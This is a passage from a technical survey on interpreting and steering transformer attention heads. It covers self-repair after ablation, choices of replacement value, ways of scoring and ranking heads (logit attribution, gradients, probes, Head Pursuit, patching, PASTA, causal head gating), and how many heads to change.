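Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small other than the three main name movers, first by the effect of removing each head from the intact model, then by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed. Eight of the 141 are documented backups. When each backup is compared with each of the other 133 heads, the backup ranks higher in 60 percent of pairs in the first ranking, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance, and in 94 percent in the second.

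Rushing and Nanda describe evidence against the idea that backup heads exist in case other heads fail. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed. They also do so on the original task if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can perform the same task, and that the first one to do it changes the residual stream so that later ones do not repeat it. They call this speculative, and note that the network does not seem to compensate for the removal of some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

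In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a person played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the removal, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the logit of the most likely token lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Removing early attention layers had a large effect on the output even though their direct effects were close to zero, so the damage came almost entirely through later layers.

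Self-repair does not require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, but McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair in a model trained without it. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they did not test this.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

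Some repair needs no response from later heads or feed-forward blocks. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, because heads that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller, so dividing by it amplifies everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

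$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head reduces the factor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 because normalisation offsets 0.19 of the loss.

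This repair restores less of the correct token's lead over a likely competitor, because it amplifies the competitor's logit too. If the competitor's logit started at 8, the correct token's lead was 2. Removing the head would reduce the lead to 1.5, and the amplification would raise it only to 1.53. Normalisation alone also cannot put an answer that has fallen behind back in the lead, since it multiplies both logits by the same positive number.

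Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They capped the share for each token between 0 and 100 percent because uncapped values were often extreme, so they treat the figure as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward block. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the ablation stops the neuron from erasing the head's contribution. Copy suppression by L10H7 can produce repair in the same way.

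A few neurons can account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron with the largest response, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. The responsible neurons vary with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

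### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that their opposition shrinks when an ablation weakens that signal, rather than that they switch on to compensate for damage. The neuron that subtracts 0.7 would be an example, since it follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

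Comparing the intact model with the ablated one cannot settle the matter. It gives only two points, and both a gradual response and a sudden switch can pass through them. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal in small steps. They used pairs of statements that differed in one fact, such as a true and a false location for the same landmark, and asked models whether each was true. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the statement shown and $a'$ on its partner, and $m$ is the midpoint between them, then setting the neuron to a value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

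$$\delta(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. If a later component $r$ always responds in proportion, its contribution to the correct verdict should follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\delta) = b_r + \gamma_r\,\delta$$

Here $b_r$ is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the first neuron. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. With $b_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$, the contribution is −0.7 in the intact model, −0.35 at a dose of one half and zero at a dose of zero. A component that switched on only after serious damage would instead stay at its normal value at first and then jump.

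The formula also explains how a component can look inactive until something else is removed. If $b_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$, the two parts cancel at a dose of 1, but at a dose of 0 the component contributes 0.3, even though its rule has not changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this account in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later components whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsehood, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at one half and minus one half with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so this result shows that the response is smooth but does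 not prove that it is exactly linear. The lines usually stopped fitting at doses beyond −1.

They then applied the method to attention heads in GPT-2 Small, changing two of the name movers. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven responded linearly, all as counterweights. Wang and colleagues had classed five of these as backups. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head. Two other backups did not respond measurably. The remaining head responded nonlinearly, but its response became nearly linear when the researchers also controlled L10H7.

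These results are strong evidence that some apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda had also found opposing neurons, but had not tested how they responded to intermediate changes. The claim that this explains self-repair in general goes beyond the evidence. Most of the experiments concern one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out components that activate only after an ablation. The GPT-2 test might miss such components because it left the third name mover active and, at moderate doses, kept the other two within their normal range instead of removing them.

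Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked to normalisation. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues exchanged activations between statements, and deleting a component is more likely to shorten the residual stream than this exchange is.

The effect of partial suppression depends on whether repair is gradual. Suppose a head adds 1 to a wrong answer and a later head subtracts 0.7 times whatever it receives, leaving 0.3. The table shows the results if the later head follows this rule at every strength of the first head.

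| Change | First head | Later head | Total for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| Halve the first head | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| Halve both heads | 0.50 | −0.175 | 0.325 |

Halving both heads makes the error slightly worse. The later head receives half the signal and then has its own output halved, so the opposition falls to a quarter while the push toward the error falls only to half. In this example, a uniform cut reduces the error only if it exceeds 57 percent. Real networks have many more components, but the calculation shows how uniform suppression can weaken the opposition to an error more than the push toward it.

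### Choosing a replacement value

A head's apparent importance also depends on what researchers replace it with. The dose formula shows why. Suppose a neuron's activations are 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and 5 and 4 on a second such pair. The average of all four values is 3.75. The table gives the dose for the true statement in each pair.

| Replacement | Pair with activations 5 and 1 | Pair with activations 5 and 4 |
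|---|---|---|
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Average, 3.75 | 0.38 | −1.5 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −9 |

In both pairs, zero ablation pushes the neuron's activation past its value for the opposite statement instead of just removing the signal. It overshoots by a wide margin in the second pair because the two natural values are close together and both are far from zero. Zero is neutral only when it lies halfway between the two natural values. Zeroing a head with a large constant output causes the same problem, because it removes something that the rest of the model always receives.

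Zero ablation can also exaggerate repair by reducing the norm of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation reduced the normalisation factor every time, mean ablation 98.75 percent of the time and resample ablation 90.66 percent of the time. Zero ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No later component could have compensated, because only normalisation follows the heads in that layer. The choice of ablation method matters less for some GPT-2 heads, where all three methods changed the factor by similar amounts.

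Mean ablation does not depend on zero being neutral, but the average over many inputs may be far from normal for a particular one. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for GPT-2's name movers, mean ablation was neutral for the typical pair of prompts. However, the mean fell outside the range between the two natural outputs for 40 percent of pairs in one head and 8 percent in the other.

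Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one the head produces on another input, so the result depends on which input is chosen. If half the possible inputs are true statements and half are false, a true statement will receive a similar activation half the time, which hardly changes the model, and an opposite one the other half, which reverses the signal. Averaging over several replacements makes the estimate steadier, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 per prompt. A natural output may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the current prompt.

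Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, instead replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. On the data used to choose it, this constant cannot make a component look more important than zero or a fixed average does. The constant is the same for every prompt, so the size of the change to the component's output still varies from one pair to the next.

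Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the test. Holding the factor fixed removes repair by normalisation from the measurement, but the tested model then differs from the one people would use after suppressing the head.

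## How heads are scored and ranked

To choose which heads to change, researchers rank all the heads by a score. The scores that need the least computation come from running the model normally and examining each head's output. Other scores come from changing a head and measuring how the model's answer changes, which takes more computation but gives direct evidence of cause and effect. The retrieval scores based on attention weights also need only a normal run, but they measure where a head attends, not what it adds to the answer.

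### Splitting a logit by head and text

Direct logit attribution relies on the residual stream being a sum. A head's output is also a sum, over the tokens it attends to, so one can divide the head's direct contribution to a logit among those tokens. Through head $h$, the token at position $t$ adds the following amount to the logit of output token $y$:

$$c_{h,t} = \alpha_t \; r_y \cdot W_O^h v_t$$

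V-Steer sets $y$ to the word that the model is about to produce. It then adds up the contributions from the system's instruction, $A$, and from the user's conflicting instruction, $B$:

$$\phi_{h,A} = \sum_{t \in A} c_{h,t}, \qquad \phi_{h,B} = \sum_{t \in B} c_{h,t}$$

It selects the head if $\phi_{h,B} > \phi_{h,A} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin.

The invented head in the chatbot example puts 0.2 of its attention on the English instruction and 0.6 on the French request. Suppose these add 0.5 and 2.0 to the logit of "Je" per unit of attention. Their contributions are then 0.10 and 1.20, so V-Steer selects the head with a margin of 0.1. If a second head had the same attention weights but its values added only 0.5 and 0.1 per unit, the contributions would be 0.10 and 0.06, and V-Steer would not select it.

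The method needs one pass through the prompt, which the model has to make anyway, plus extra arithmetic that takes about as much computation as producing one more token. With V-Steer, Llama 3.1 8B took 10.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.3 without it.

The method also requires the locations of the two instructions. Zeng and colleagues found these on Control Illusion by matching text. When they used the whole system and user messages instead, compliance hardly changed in the simple/Pure setting but fell from 79.2 to 49.0 percent in the rich/Task setting. They also tried to find the instructions automatically by sorting heads into two groups by attention pattern. This gave 34.2 percent compliance in the simple/Pure setting, compared with 83.5 percent for text matching.

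Direct logit attribution misses any effect that passes through later layers. A head that finds the request for French and passes it to a later head may add nothing directly to the logit of "Je". V-Steer's scores also depend on a single output word. That works well when the first word shows the language of the reply, but the first word is little help in predicting whether a reply will reach a minimum length.

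The selection rule also includes no check that the edit will help. Suppose the English instruction adds 0.8 to the logit of "Je" through one head and the French request adds 1.0. V-Steer selects this head and multiplies the first contribution by 3.5 and the second by 0.25. Their total rises from 1.8 to 3.05, which directly favours the French word. The edit could still be useful if it raised the logit of an English word by more, but the selection rule does not take any other word's logit into account.

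### Estimating later effects with gradients

Gradient-based importance takes the rest of the network into account. After a normal run, one works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each attention block's output would change the log-probability of the predicted token. If $g$ is this gradient, a head's score for a span of text $S$ is

$$\sum_{t \in S} \alpha_t \; g \cdot W_O^h v_t$$

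The formula is the same as for direct logit attribution except that $g$ replaces $r_y$. If a later head amplifies what this one writes, $g$ reflects the amplification. Computing $g$ requires one additional backward pass per prompt and enough memory to store the intermediate results that the pass uses.

In their pruning experiments, Michel and colleagues took the absolute value of a similar estimate for each example and then averaged. This is sensible for pruning, where any large effect is a reason to keep a head. But a head that contributes to an error gets the same score as one that counteracts it equally strongly, so the score cannot be used to decide which of the two to suppress.

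Zeng and colleagues describe the gradient score as capturing a head's total effect, but a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a logit equals $\min(1, 2s)$, where $s$ is the strength of a head. At full strength, $s = 1$, weakening the head slightly doesn't change the logit, so the gradient is zero, but removing the head lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

V-Steer worked about equally well with either score, so the one that takes less compute was evidently almost as good for that task, although the two may have selected different heads.

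### Detecting a concept in a head's output

Other methods start from a concept, such as truthfulness or colour, and look for heads whose outputs carry it. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. For head $h$, it estimates the probability that an input has the property as

$$p = \sigma(w_h \cdot o_h + b_h)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets $w_h$ and $b_h$. Researchers train one probe per head and rank the heads by how accurately their probes classify new examples. Head selection of this kind goes back to Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023.

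Probing takes little compute because one run of the model on each example provides the outputs of all heads. But when there are many heads and few test examples, some heads can rank highly by chance. If 1,024 probes guess at random on 100 examples, their accuracies will average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best will typically reach about 66 percent. Researchers should therefore check the selected heads on new examples.

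A more basic problem, raised in *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), is that a probe can detect information the model does not use. In Gong's N-back experiments, for example, a classifier could read the right answer from models that then gave the wrong one. *Causal Head Gating* also notes that a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form, while a complex probe can learn accidental patterns. Nor does a probe's accuracy show the direction of a head's effect. It may show that a head distinguishes true statements from false ones, but not whether the head makes the model more truthful.

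Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, use a single vector for the concept instead of a classifier for each head. One way to obtain it is to subtract the average residual stream on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. If $v_c$ is the concept vector, $D$ a set of inputs with the concept and $a_h(x)$ what head $h$ adds to the residual stream, the score is the average cosine similarity:

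$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \cos\left(a_h(x), v_c\right)$$

A head's score is positive if it writes in the direction of the concept and negative if it writes in the opposite direction. Once the concept vector is known, scoring takes one run of the model per input. Because cosine similarity ignores the length of a head's output, a head that writes very little can rank above one with a much larger effect.

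### Matching outputs to words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, define a concept by a list of words. Each word in the model's vocabulary has a vector $r_y$, which the model uses to calculate that word's logit. If a head specialises in colour, a few of the vectors for colour words should be enough to reconstruct most of its output. The method works as follows:

1. It records the head's output on a set of examples, averaged over the tokens of each input.
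2. It finds the word vector on the list that lines up most strongly with these outputs, taking all the examples together.
3. It reconstructs the outputs as closely as possible from the vectors chosen so far and subtracts the result.
4. It looks for the vector that best matches what remains and repeats the process, typically 50 times.

The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the reconstruction explains. Suppose the vectors for "red" and "blue" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a head outputs (3, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 2) on two examples. If we measure variation by squared length, the total is 30. The two vectors account for all of it except the 4 from the last coordinate, so the score is 26/30, or 0.87. A head with outputs (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 4) would score 2/43, or 0.05.

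A simpler alternative, the logit lens, multiplies an internal vector by the word vectors to see which words score highest. Basile and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the first step of their procedure, Head Pursuit, on a single example. They compared the two methods by reversing the outputs of selected heads in Mistral 7B, a language model, while it answered trivia questions. Reversing eight or more heads that Head Pursuit linked to country names harmed country answers more than other answers. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit for country names affected both kinds of answer about equally.

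The advantage was smaller for reducing toxic replies. Reversing 32 heads chosen by Head Pursuit cut the number of toxic replies to 66 percent of the original on one benchmark and 49 percent on another, compared with 71 and 68 percent for heads chosen by the logit lens. With eight heads, the logit lens did slightly better on the second benchmark, cutting toxic replies to 81 percent of the original, compared with 83 percent for Head Pursuit.

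Head Pursuit depends on the quality of the word list, and Basile and colleagues acknowledge that sums of word vectors may not capture everything a head represents. The score measures how strongly a head's output lines up with a word vector but not in which direction, so a head that suppresses colour words can score as highly as one that promotes them. A researcher who relied on the score alone could easily amplify a copy-suppressing head, such as GPT-2's L10H7, when the aim was to weaken it. Because the score is a share of the head's own output, it also does not measure how much that output affects the answer.

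### Changing one head at a time

Ablating heads one by one measures their effect directly. A head's score is the model's performance with the head intact minus its performance without it, so the score is positive if the head helps and negative if it does harm. Each head needs its own evaluation, so a model with 1,024 heads and a test set of 500 examples requires 512,000 runs.

The result reflects the head's effects through later layers, including self-repair, so it is useful to someone who plans to ablate the head. It is of little use for predicting the effects of reweighting the head's attention, because a head that does harm when it attends to one part of the prompt may help when it attends to another.

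Path patching is more specific because it compares two prompts, such as the misleading and neutral questions that Jiang and colleagues used to find driving and resisting heads. For their 256 prompt pairs and a model with 1,024 heads, path patching takes 512 normal runs and 262,144 patched ones. The runs are short because the model only reads the prompt and assigns probabilities to two answers.

In this version of path patching, later layers can respond to the patched output, so the signed score includes indirect effects. Strict path patching lets a change travel only along chosen routes through the network, which helps separate those effects.

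The choice of the second prompt determines what patching can detect. A head that promotes "cat" equally on the misleading and neutral questions scores zero, even if it contributes to the error. Suitable pairs can also be hard to find. Jiang and colleagues scored heads on questions about objects because these have clear one-word answers. Nam and colleagues point out that two competition mathematics problems may not share a template, and that models often solve such problems in many steps.

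### Trying the steering on each head

PASTA's profiling skips the question of what a head contributes and tests the planned intervention directly. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, steered one head at a time and ranked the heads by the model's performance on each task. They then kept the heads that appeared among the top $k$ for every task:

$$\mathcal{H} = \bigcap_{i=1}^{4} R^{(i)}_{1:k}$$

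where $R^{(i)}_{1:k}$ is the top of the ranking for task $i$. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes about 4.1 million test answers. It has to happen only once per model, and it needs access to the attention weights but not to gradients or the model's parameters.

Long lists share more heads by chance, so a head's appearance in all four is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were short. If the rankings were unrelated, four lists of $k$ heads each would have $1{,}024 \times (k/1{,}024)^4$ heads in common on average.

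| Heads kept per task | Heads in all four lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 8 |
| 400 | 53 | 24 |
| 500 | 86 | 58 |

The overlap exceeds chance at every list length, so some heads seem useful for steering in general. But as the lists grow, more of the selected heads could be there by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the best heads for each task separately, and using a combined list of every head that did well on any task. In LLaMA-7B, the average score was 96.6 with task-specific heads, 95.5 with the heads common to all tasks and 92.2 with the combined list. Task-specific heads also did best in GPT-J, with 93.3, but there the combined list (88.2) did better than the common heads (85.2). To test whether a selection works on a new task, they left each task out of the profiling in turn. LLaMA-7B averaged 85.9 on the omitted tasks, compared with 67.3 without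 steering and 95.5 with profiling on all four tasks.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, reduced the cost with a method called AutoPASTA, which searches by layer first. It steers all the heads in one layer together, repeats this for every layer and keeps the best $l$ layers. Only then does it test individual heads, and only in those layers. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of trials falls from $LH$ to

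$$L + lH$$

For 32 layers of 32 heads and $l = 6$, this takes 224 trials (32 + 192) instead of 1,024. The table compares the resulting selections in Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions, where the model answers questions from a supplied text. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

| Search | Trials | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.13 |
| Every head separately | 1,024 | 14.81 |
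| Groups of eight neighbouring heads | 128 | 12.12 |
| Best layers first | 224 | 15.41 |

The layer-first search scored slightly higher than testing every head, even though it can miss a useful head in a layer that does badly as a whole. This may be because steering a whole layer shows how its heads work together, which testing them one at a time cannot. However, the comparison covers one model and one dataset, so it mainly suggests that searching by layer first loses little accuracy.

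In the same experiments, Llama 3 8B got 33.5 percent exact matches on Natural Questions when the heads were chosen on that dataset, and 41.2 percent when they were chosen on HotpotQA. A head that scores high during profiling therefore may not belong to the best set, even for the same kind of question.

### Two heads that look useless separately

All these methods score heads individually, which can hide heads that do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right answer from the prompt to a point where a later component reads it. The component needs only one full-strength copy. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two heads, with 1 as the normal value, let the right answer's lead over the wrong one be

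$$\text{lead} = 3 \min(1,\, a + b) - 1$$

| Head A | Head B | Lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 2 | – |
| Removed | Intact | 2 | 0 |
| Intact | Removed | 2 | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | −1 | −3 |

Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but ablating both makes the model choose the wrong answer. Patching in an output without the copied answer gives the same scores as ablation. The gradient is also zero, because the later component still receives more than it needs after a small cut to either head. Direct logit attribution is zero too, since neither head writes to the logit directly. In a real model, these scores would be close to zero rather than exactly zero.

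Removing every low-scoring head would remove both A and B, and the model would no longer give the right answer. Testing heads in pairs would reveal this problem, unless a third head also copied the answer.

### Fitting gates on all heads at once

Nam and colleagues' causal head gating scores heads jointly. Like Voita and colleagues' pruning method, it multiplies each head's output by a trainable gate $G_h$, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), but it keeps the model's own parameters fixed. Training adjusts the gates to raise the probability the model assigns to the correct text for a task. It closes a gate if doing so raises that probability and keeps the gate open if closing it would lower the probability.

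The difficulty is a head that makes no difference. Its gate may stay near 1 simply because nothing moves it, which would make the head look useful. Nam and colleagues therefore add a small pressure on every gate. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \rho \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the correct continuation. The function $\sigma^{-1}(G_h) = \log\frac{G_h}{1 - G_h}$ rises as a gate opens, and they clip it so that the second term cannot outweigh the first. A positive $\rho$ rewards open gates and a negative one rewards closed gates.

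They fit the gates in three stages:

1. With $\rho = 0$, training finds a common starting point.
2. From there, a fit with positive $\rho$ gives the gates $G^+$.
3. From the same starting point, a fit with negative $\rho$ gives the gates $G^-$.

Under pressure to open or close, the gate of a head that the task depends on stays open, and the gate of a harmful head stays closed. If a head makes little difference, its gate follows whichever pressure is applied. The fits share a starting point because they could otherwise arrive at different sets of heads for reasons unrelated to the pressure. The table applies the scores to three invented heads.

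| Gate under pressure to open, $G^+$ | Gate under pressure to close, $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1 - G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The first head is facilitating, the second interfering and the third irrelevant. Because each head has only one trainable number, fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The method doesn't need paired prompts or one-word answers, so it also works on long mathematical solutions.

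Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters on syntax, common sense and mathematics. Starting from the gates $G^+$, they closed facilitating, irrelevant and interfering heads in turn. As expected from the labels, the probability of the correct text fell when they closed facilitating heads, stayed about the same for irrelevant heads and rose for interfering heads. These results confirm the labels when the other heads have their fitted gates, but they don't establish what changing the same heads would do in the intact model.

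### Why joint and individual scores disagree

Gating treats the redundant pair differently from ablation. If training favors open gates, both can stay at 1. If it favors closed gates, it can close either one but not both, because the right answer needs one full copy between them. One fit may keep A open and close B, making A look facilitating and B irrelevant. Another may do the reverse, and a third may leave both half open. A single fit can therefore show that the pair matters, but not that the heads are interchangeable.

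Ablation and gating can also disagree when heads oppose each other. In the earlier example, one head pushes toward a wrong answer and a later head subtracts 0.7 times whatever it receives. Ablating the later head in the intact model makes the error worse, so that head scores as useful. Gating can instead close the first head, leaving the later head with nothing to oppose, so it scores as irrelevant. Both results are correct, but the first applies to the intact model and the second to the model with the first head closed.

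Nam and colleagues repeated each fit ten times from different random starting points. The table shows the percentage of heads in Llama 3.1 8B with a facilitating or interfering score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every fit | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
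| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

On syntax, the two "at least one" figures sum to 127.7 percent, so at least 27.7 percent of the heads must have received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Suppressing the heads that a single fit labels as interfering therefore means relying on labels that another fit might reverse. Suppressing only the heads that every fit labels as interfering is safer, but on syntax no head meets that condition.

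Joint fitting partly agrees with patching. In Llama 3.2 3B, heads that patching had identified as important for simple word tasks and abstract patterns had significantly higher facilitating scores than other heads. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits. This test is lenient, since most heads are facilitating in some fit, but both groups of heads were treated the same way. Nam and colleagues suggest that patching finds few false positives but misses many relevant heads, while gating finds more heads but is less precise.

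A variant called contrastive gating looks for the heads responsible for one part of a task. It trains a single set of gates to preserve one version of the task and disrupt another, such as forming plurals from an instruction and from worked examples. In one test, Nam and colleagues trained the gates on five other word tasks and then applied them to plurals, where accuracy without gating was 98 percent for both kinds of prompt. Gates trained to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy to 92 percent on prompts with examples and to zero on prompts with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse lowered accuracy to zero on prompts with examples, but also to 21 percent on prompts with instructions. The heads for the two skills can therefore be separated to some extent, but how well depends on the task.

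Even a stable gate does not show what a head computes. Because gates cannot exceed 1, the method also does not test whether amplifying a head would help. Nam and colleagues recommend using gating to find candidate heads and patching to investigate them.

The table compares the methods. "Indirect effects" are those that reach the answer through later layers.

| Method | Cost | Does the score have a sign? | Does it capture indirect effects? |
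|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | One normal run per prompt | Yes | No |
| Gradient-based importance | One normal run and one backward pass per prompt | Yes, unless one takes absolute values | Approximately, for small changes |
| Linear probe | One run per labelled example, then one small classifier per head | No | No |
| Similarity to a concept vector | One run per example, once the vector is known | Yes | No |
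| Head Pursuit | One run per example, then one reconstruction per head | No | No |
| Single-head ablation | One evaluation per head | Yes | Yes, including self-repair |
| Path patching | Two normal runs per pair of prompts, plus one patched run per head | Yes | Yes, if later layers can respond |
| PASTA profiling | One evaluation per head and task, with about 1,000 examples each | Yes, relative to no steering | Yes |
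| AutoPASTA profiling | One evaluation per layer, then one per head in the best layers | Yes, relative to no steering | Yes |
| Causal head gating | Three fits of all gates, repeated from several starting points | Yes, facilitating or interfering | Yes, including interactions between heads |

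## Choosing how many heads to change, how much and when

Ranking heads does not determine how many to change. Methods that rank heads have changed from 3 to 38 percent of them. These methods also differ in how much they change each head and in whether they act on every prompt, so a number of heads that works for one method may not suit another.

### How many heads

PASTA's experiments steered 53 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B (5 percent) and 153 of the 448 in GPT-J (34 percent). A rule of thumb of 50 to 150 heads roughly covers both counts, but the same number of heads would be a much larger share of the total in GPT-J than in LLaMA-7B.

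Percentages are not much easier to transfer. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce CREST, which shortens reasoning models' drafts by suppressing detours such as rechecking and backtracking. They labelled a step as a detour if it contained a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", trained a probe for each head on its output at the end of every step, and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. In models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, changing about the top 38 percent of heads gave the best balance of accuracy and length.

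They chose this figure using problems from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2022 to 2024, and also used these problems as a test set. On these 90 problems, CREST shortened the smaller model's answers from 17,034 to 13,388 tokens on average and raised its accuracy from 17.8 to 20.0 percent, a gain of two problems. The larger model's answers became 31 percent shorter with no change in accuracy.

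Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the setting transfers. On GPQA-D, a set of graduate-level science questions, CREST raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.3 to 40.9 percent and shortened its answers. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the number of detours by intervening on only 7 percent of heads, so 38 percent isn't a minimum.

CREST can change many heads partly because it changes each one only briefly. It acts on the last token of each reasoning step, where it removes the part of the head's output $x$ that points in the direction $v$ associated with detours. It then restores the output's original length:

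$$\hat{x} = \|x\| \, \frac{x - (x \cdot v)\,v}{\|x - (x \cdot v)\,v\|}$$

For example, if $x$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 4), and rescaling to the original length gives (0, 5). PASTA's hundredfold change in relative attention is usually a much larger disturbance than this.

CodeSteer, the method in *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, steers about a quarter of the heads in each layer it changes. It changes only late layers, so it steers a smaller share of the model's heads overall. In each of these layers, it picks the heads that already attend most to the relevant code when the model starts its answer, as measured on a small calibration set of programs.

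Jiang and colleagues changed far fewer heads with MACI, their method for questions with a false premise. MACI sets the outputs of 30 to 64 driving heads to zero, depending on the model. They tried between 0.5 and 15 percent of all heads on a validation set. Changing fewer heads left more hallucinations, while changing more made the models less accurate on neutral questions.

| Method | Heads changed | Change to each head | Data used for the choice |
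|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 5% in LLaMA-7B, 34% in GPT-J | Attention on unmarked text × 0.01 | Training examples from four tasks |
| CREST | About 38% | One direction removed after each reasoning step | AIME 2022–2024, two models |
| CodeSteer | About a quarter of each steered layer | Attention shifted toward relevant code | Small set of programs, to choose which heads |
| MACI | About 3–6% | Output set to zero | Validation questions about objects |

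The best number of heads to change depends on how much changing one more would help and how much harm it would do, so these figures don't give a general rule. Suppose changing the top four heads would reduce errors by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, and each change would lower accuracy on other tasks by 1.5 points. If both kinds of point matter equally, we should change three heads. If accuracy on other tasks matters three times as much, the harm from each change is equivalent to 4.5 points and we should change only one head. A gentler intervention would alter both the benefit and the harm, so we have to choose the number of heads and the strength of the intervention together.

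### Separating a concept or misdirecting attention

The right number of heads also depends on what the ranking measures. Methods that steer by adding a vector to each head often rank heads by how well that vector separates examples with a concept from examples without it. *Don't Lose Focus*, from May 2026, compares this ranking with one based on how much the vector would misdirect the head's attention.

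Adding $\lambda r$ to a head's query changes the attention score of token $j$ by $\lambda \, r \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. Renormalisation cancels any change that is the same for every token, so only differences between the tokens' keys can redirect attention.

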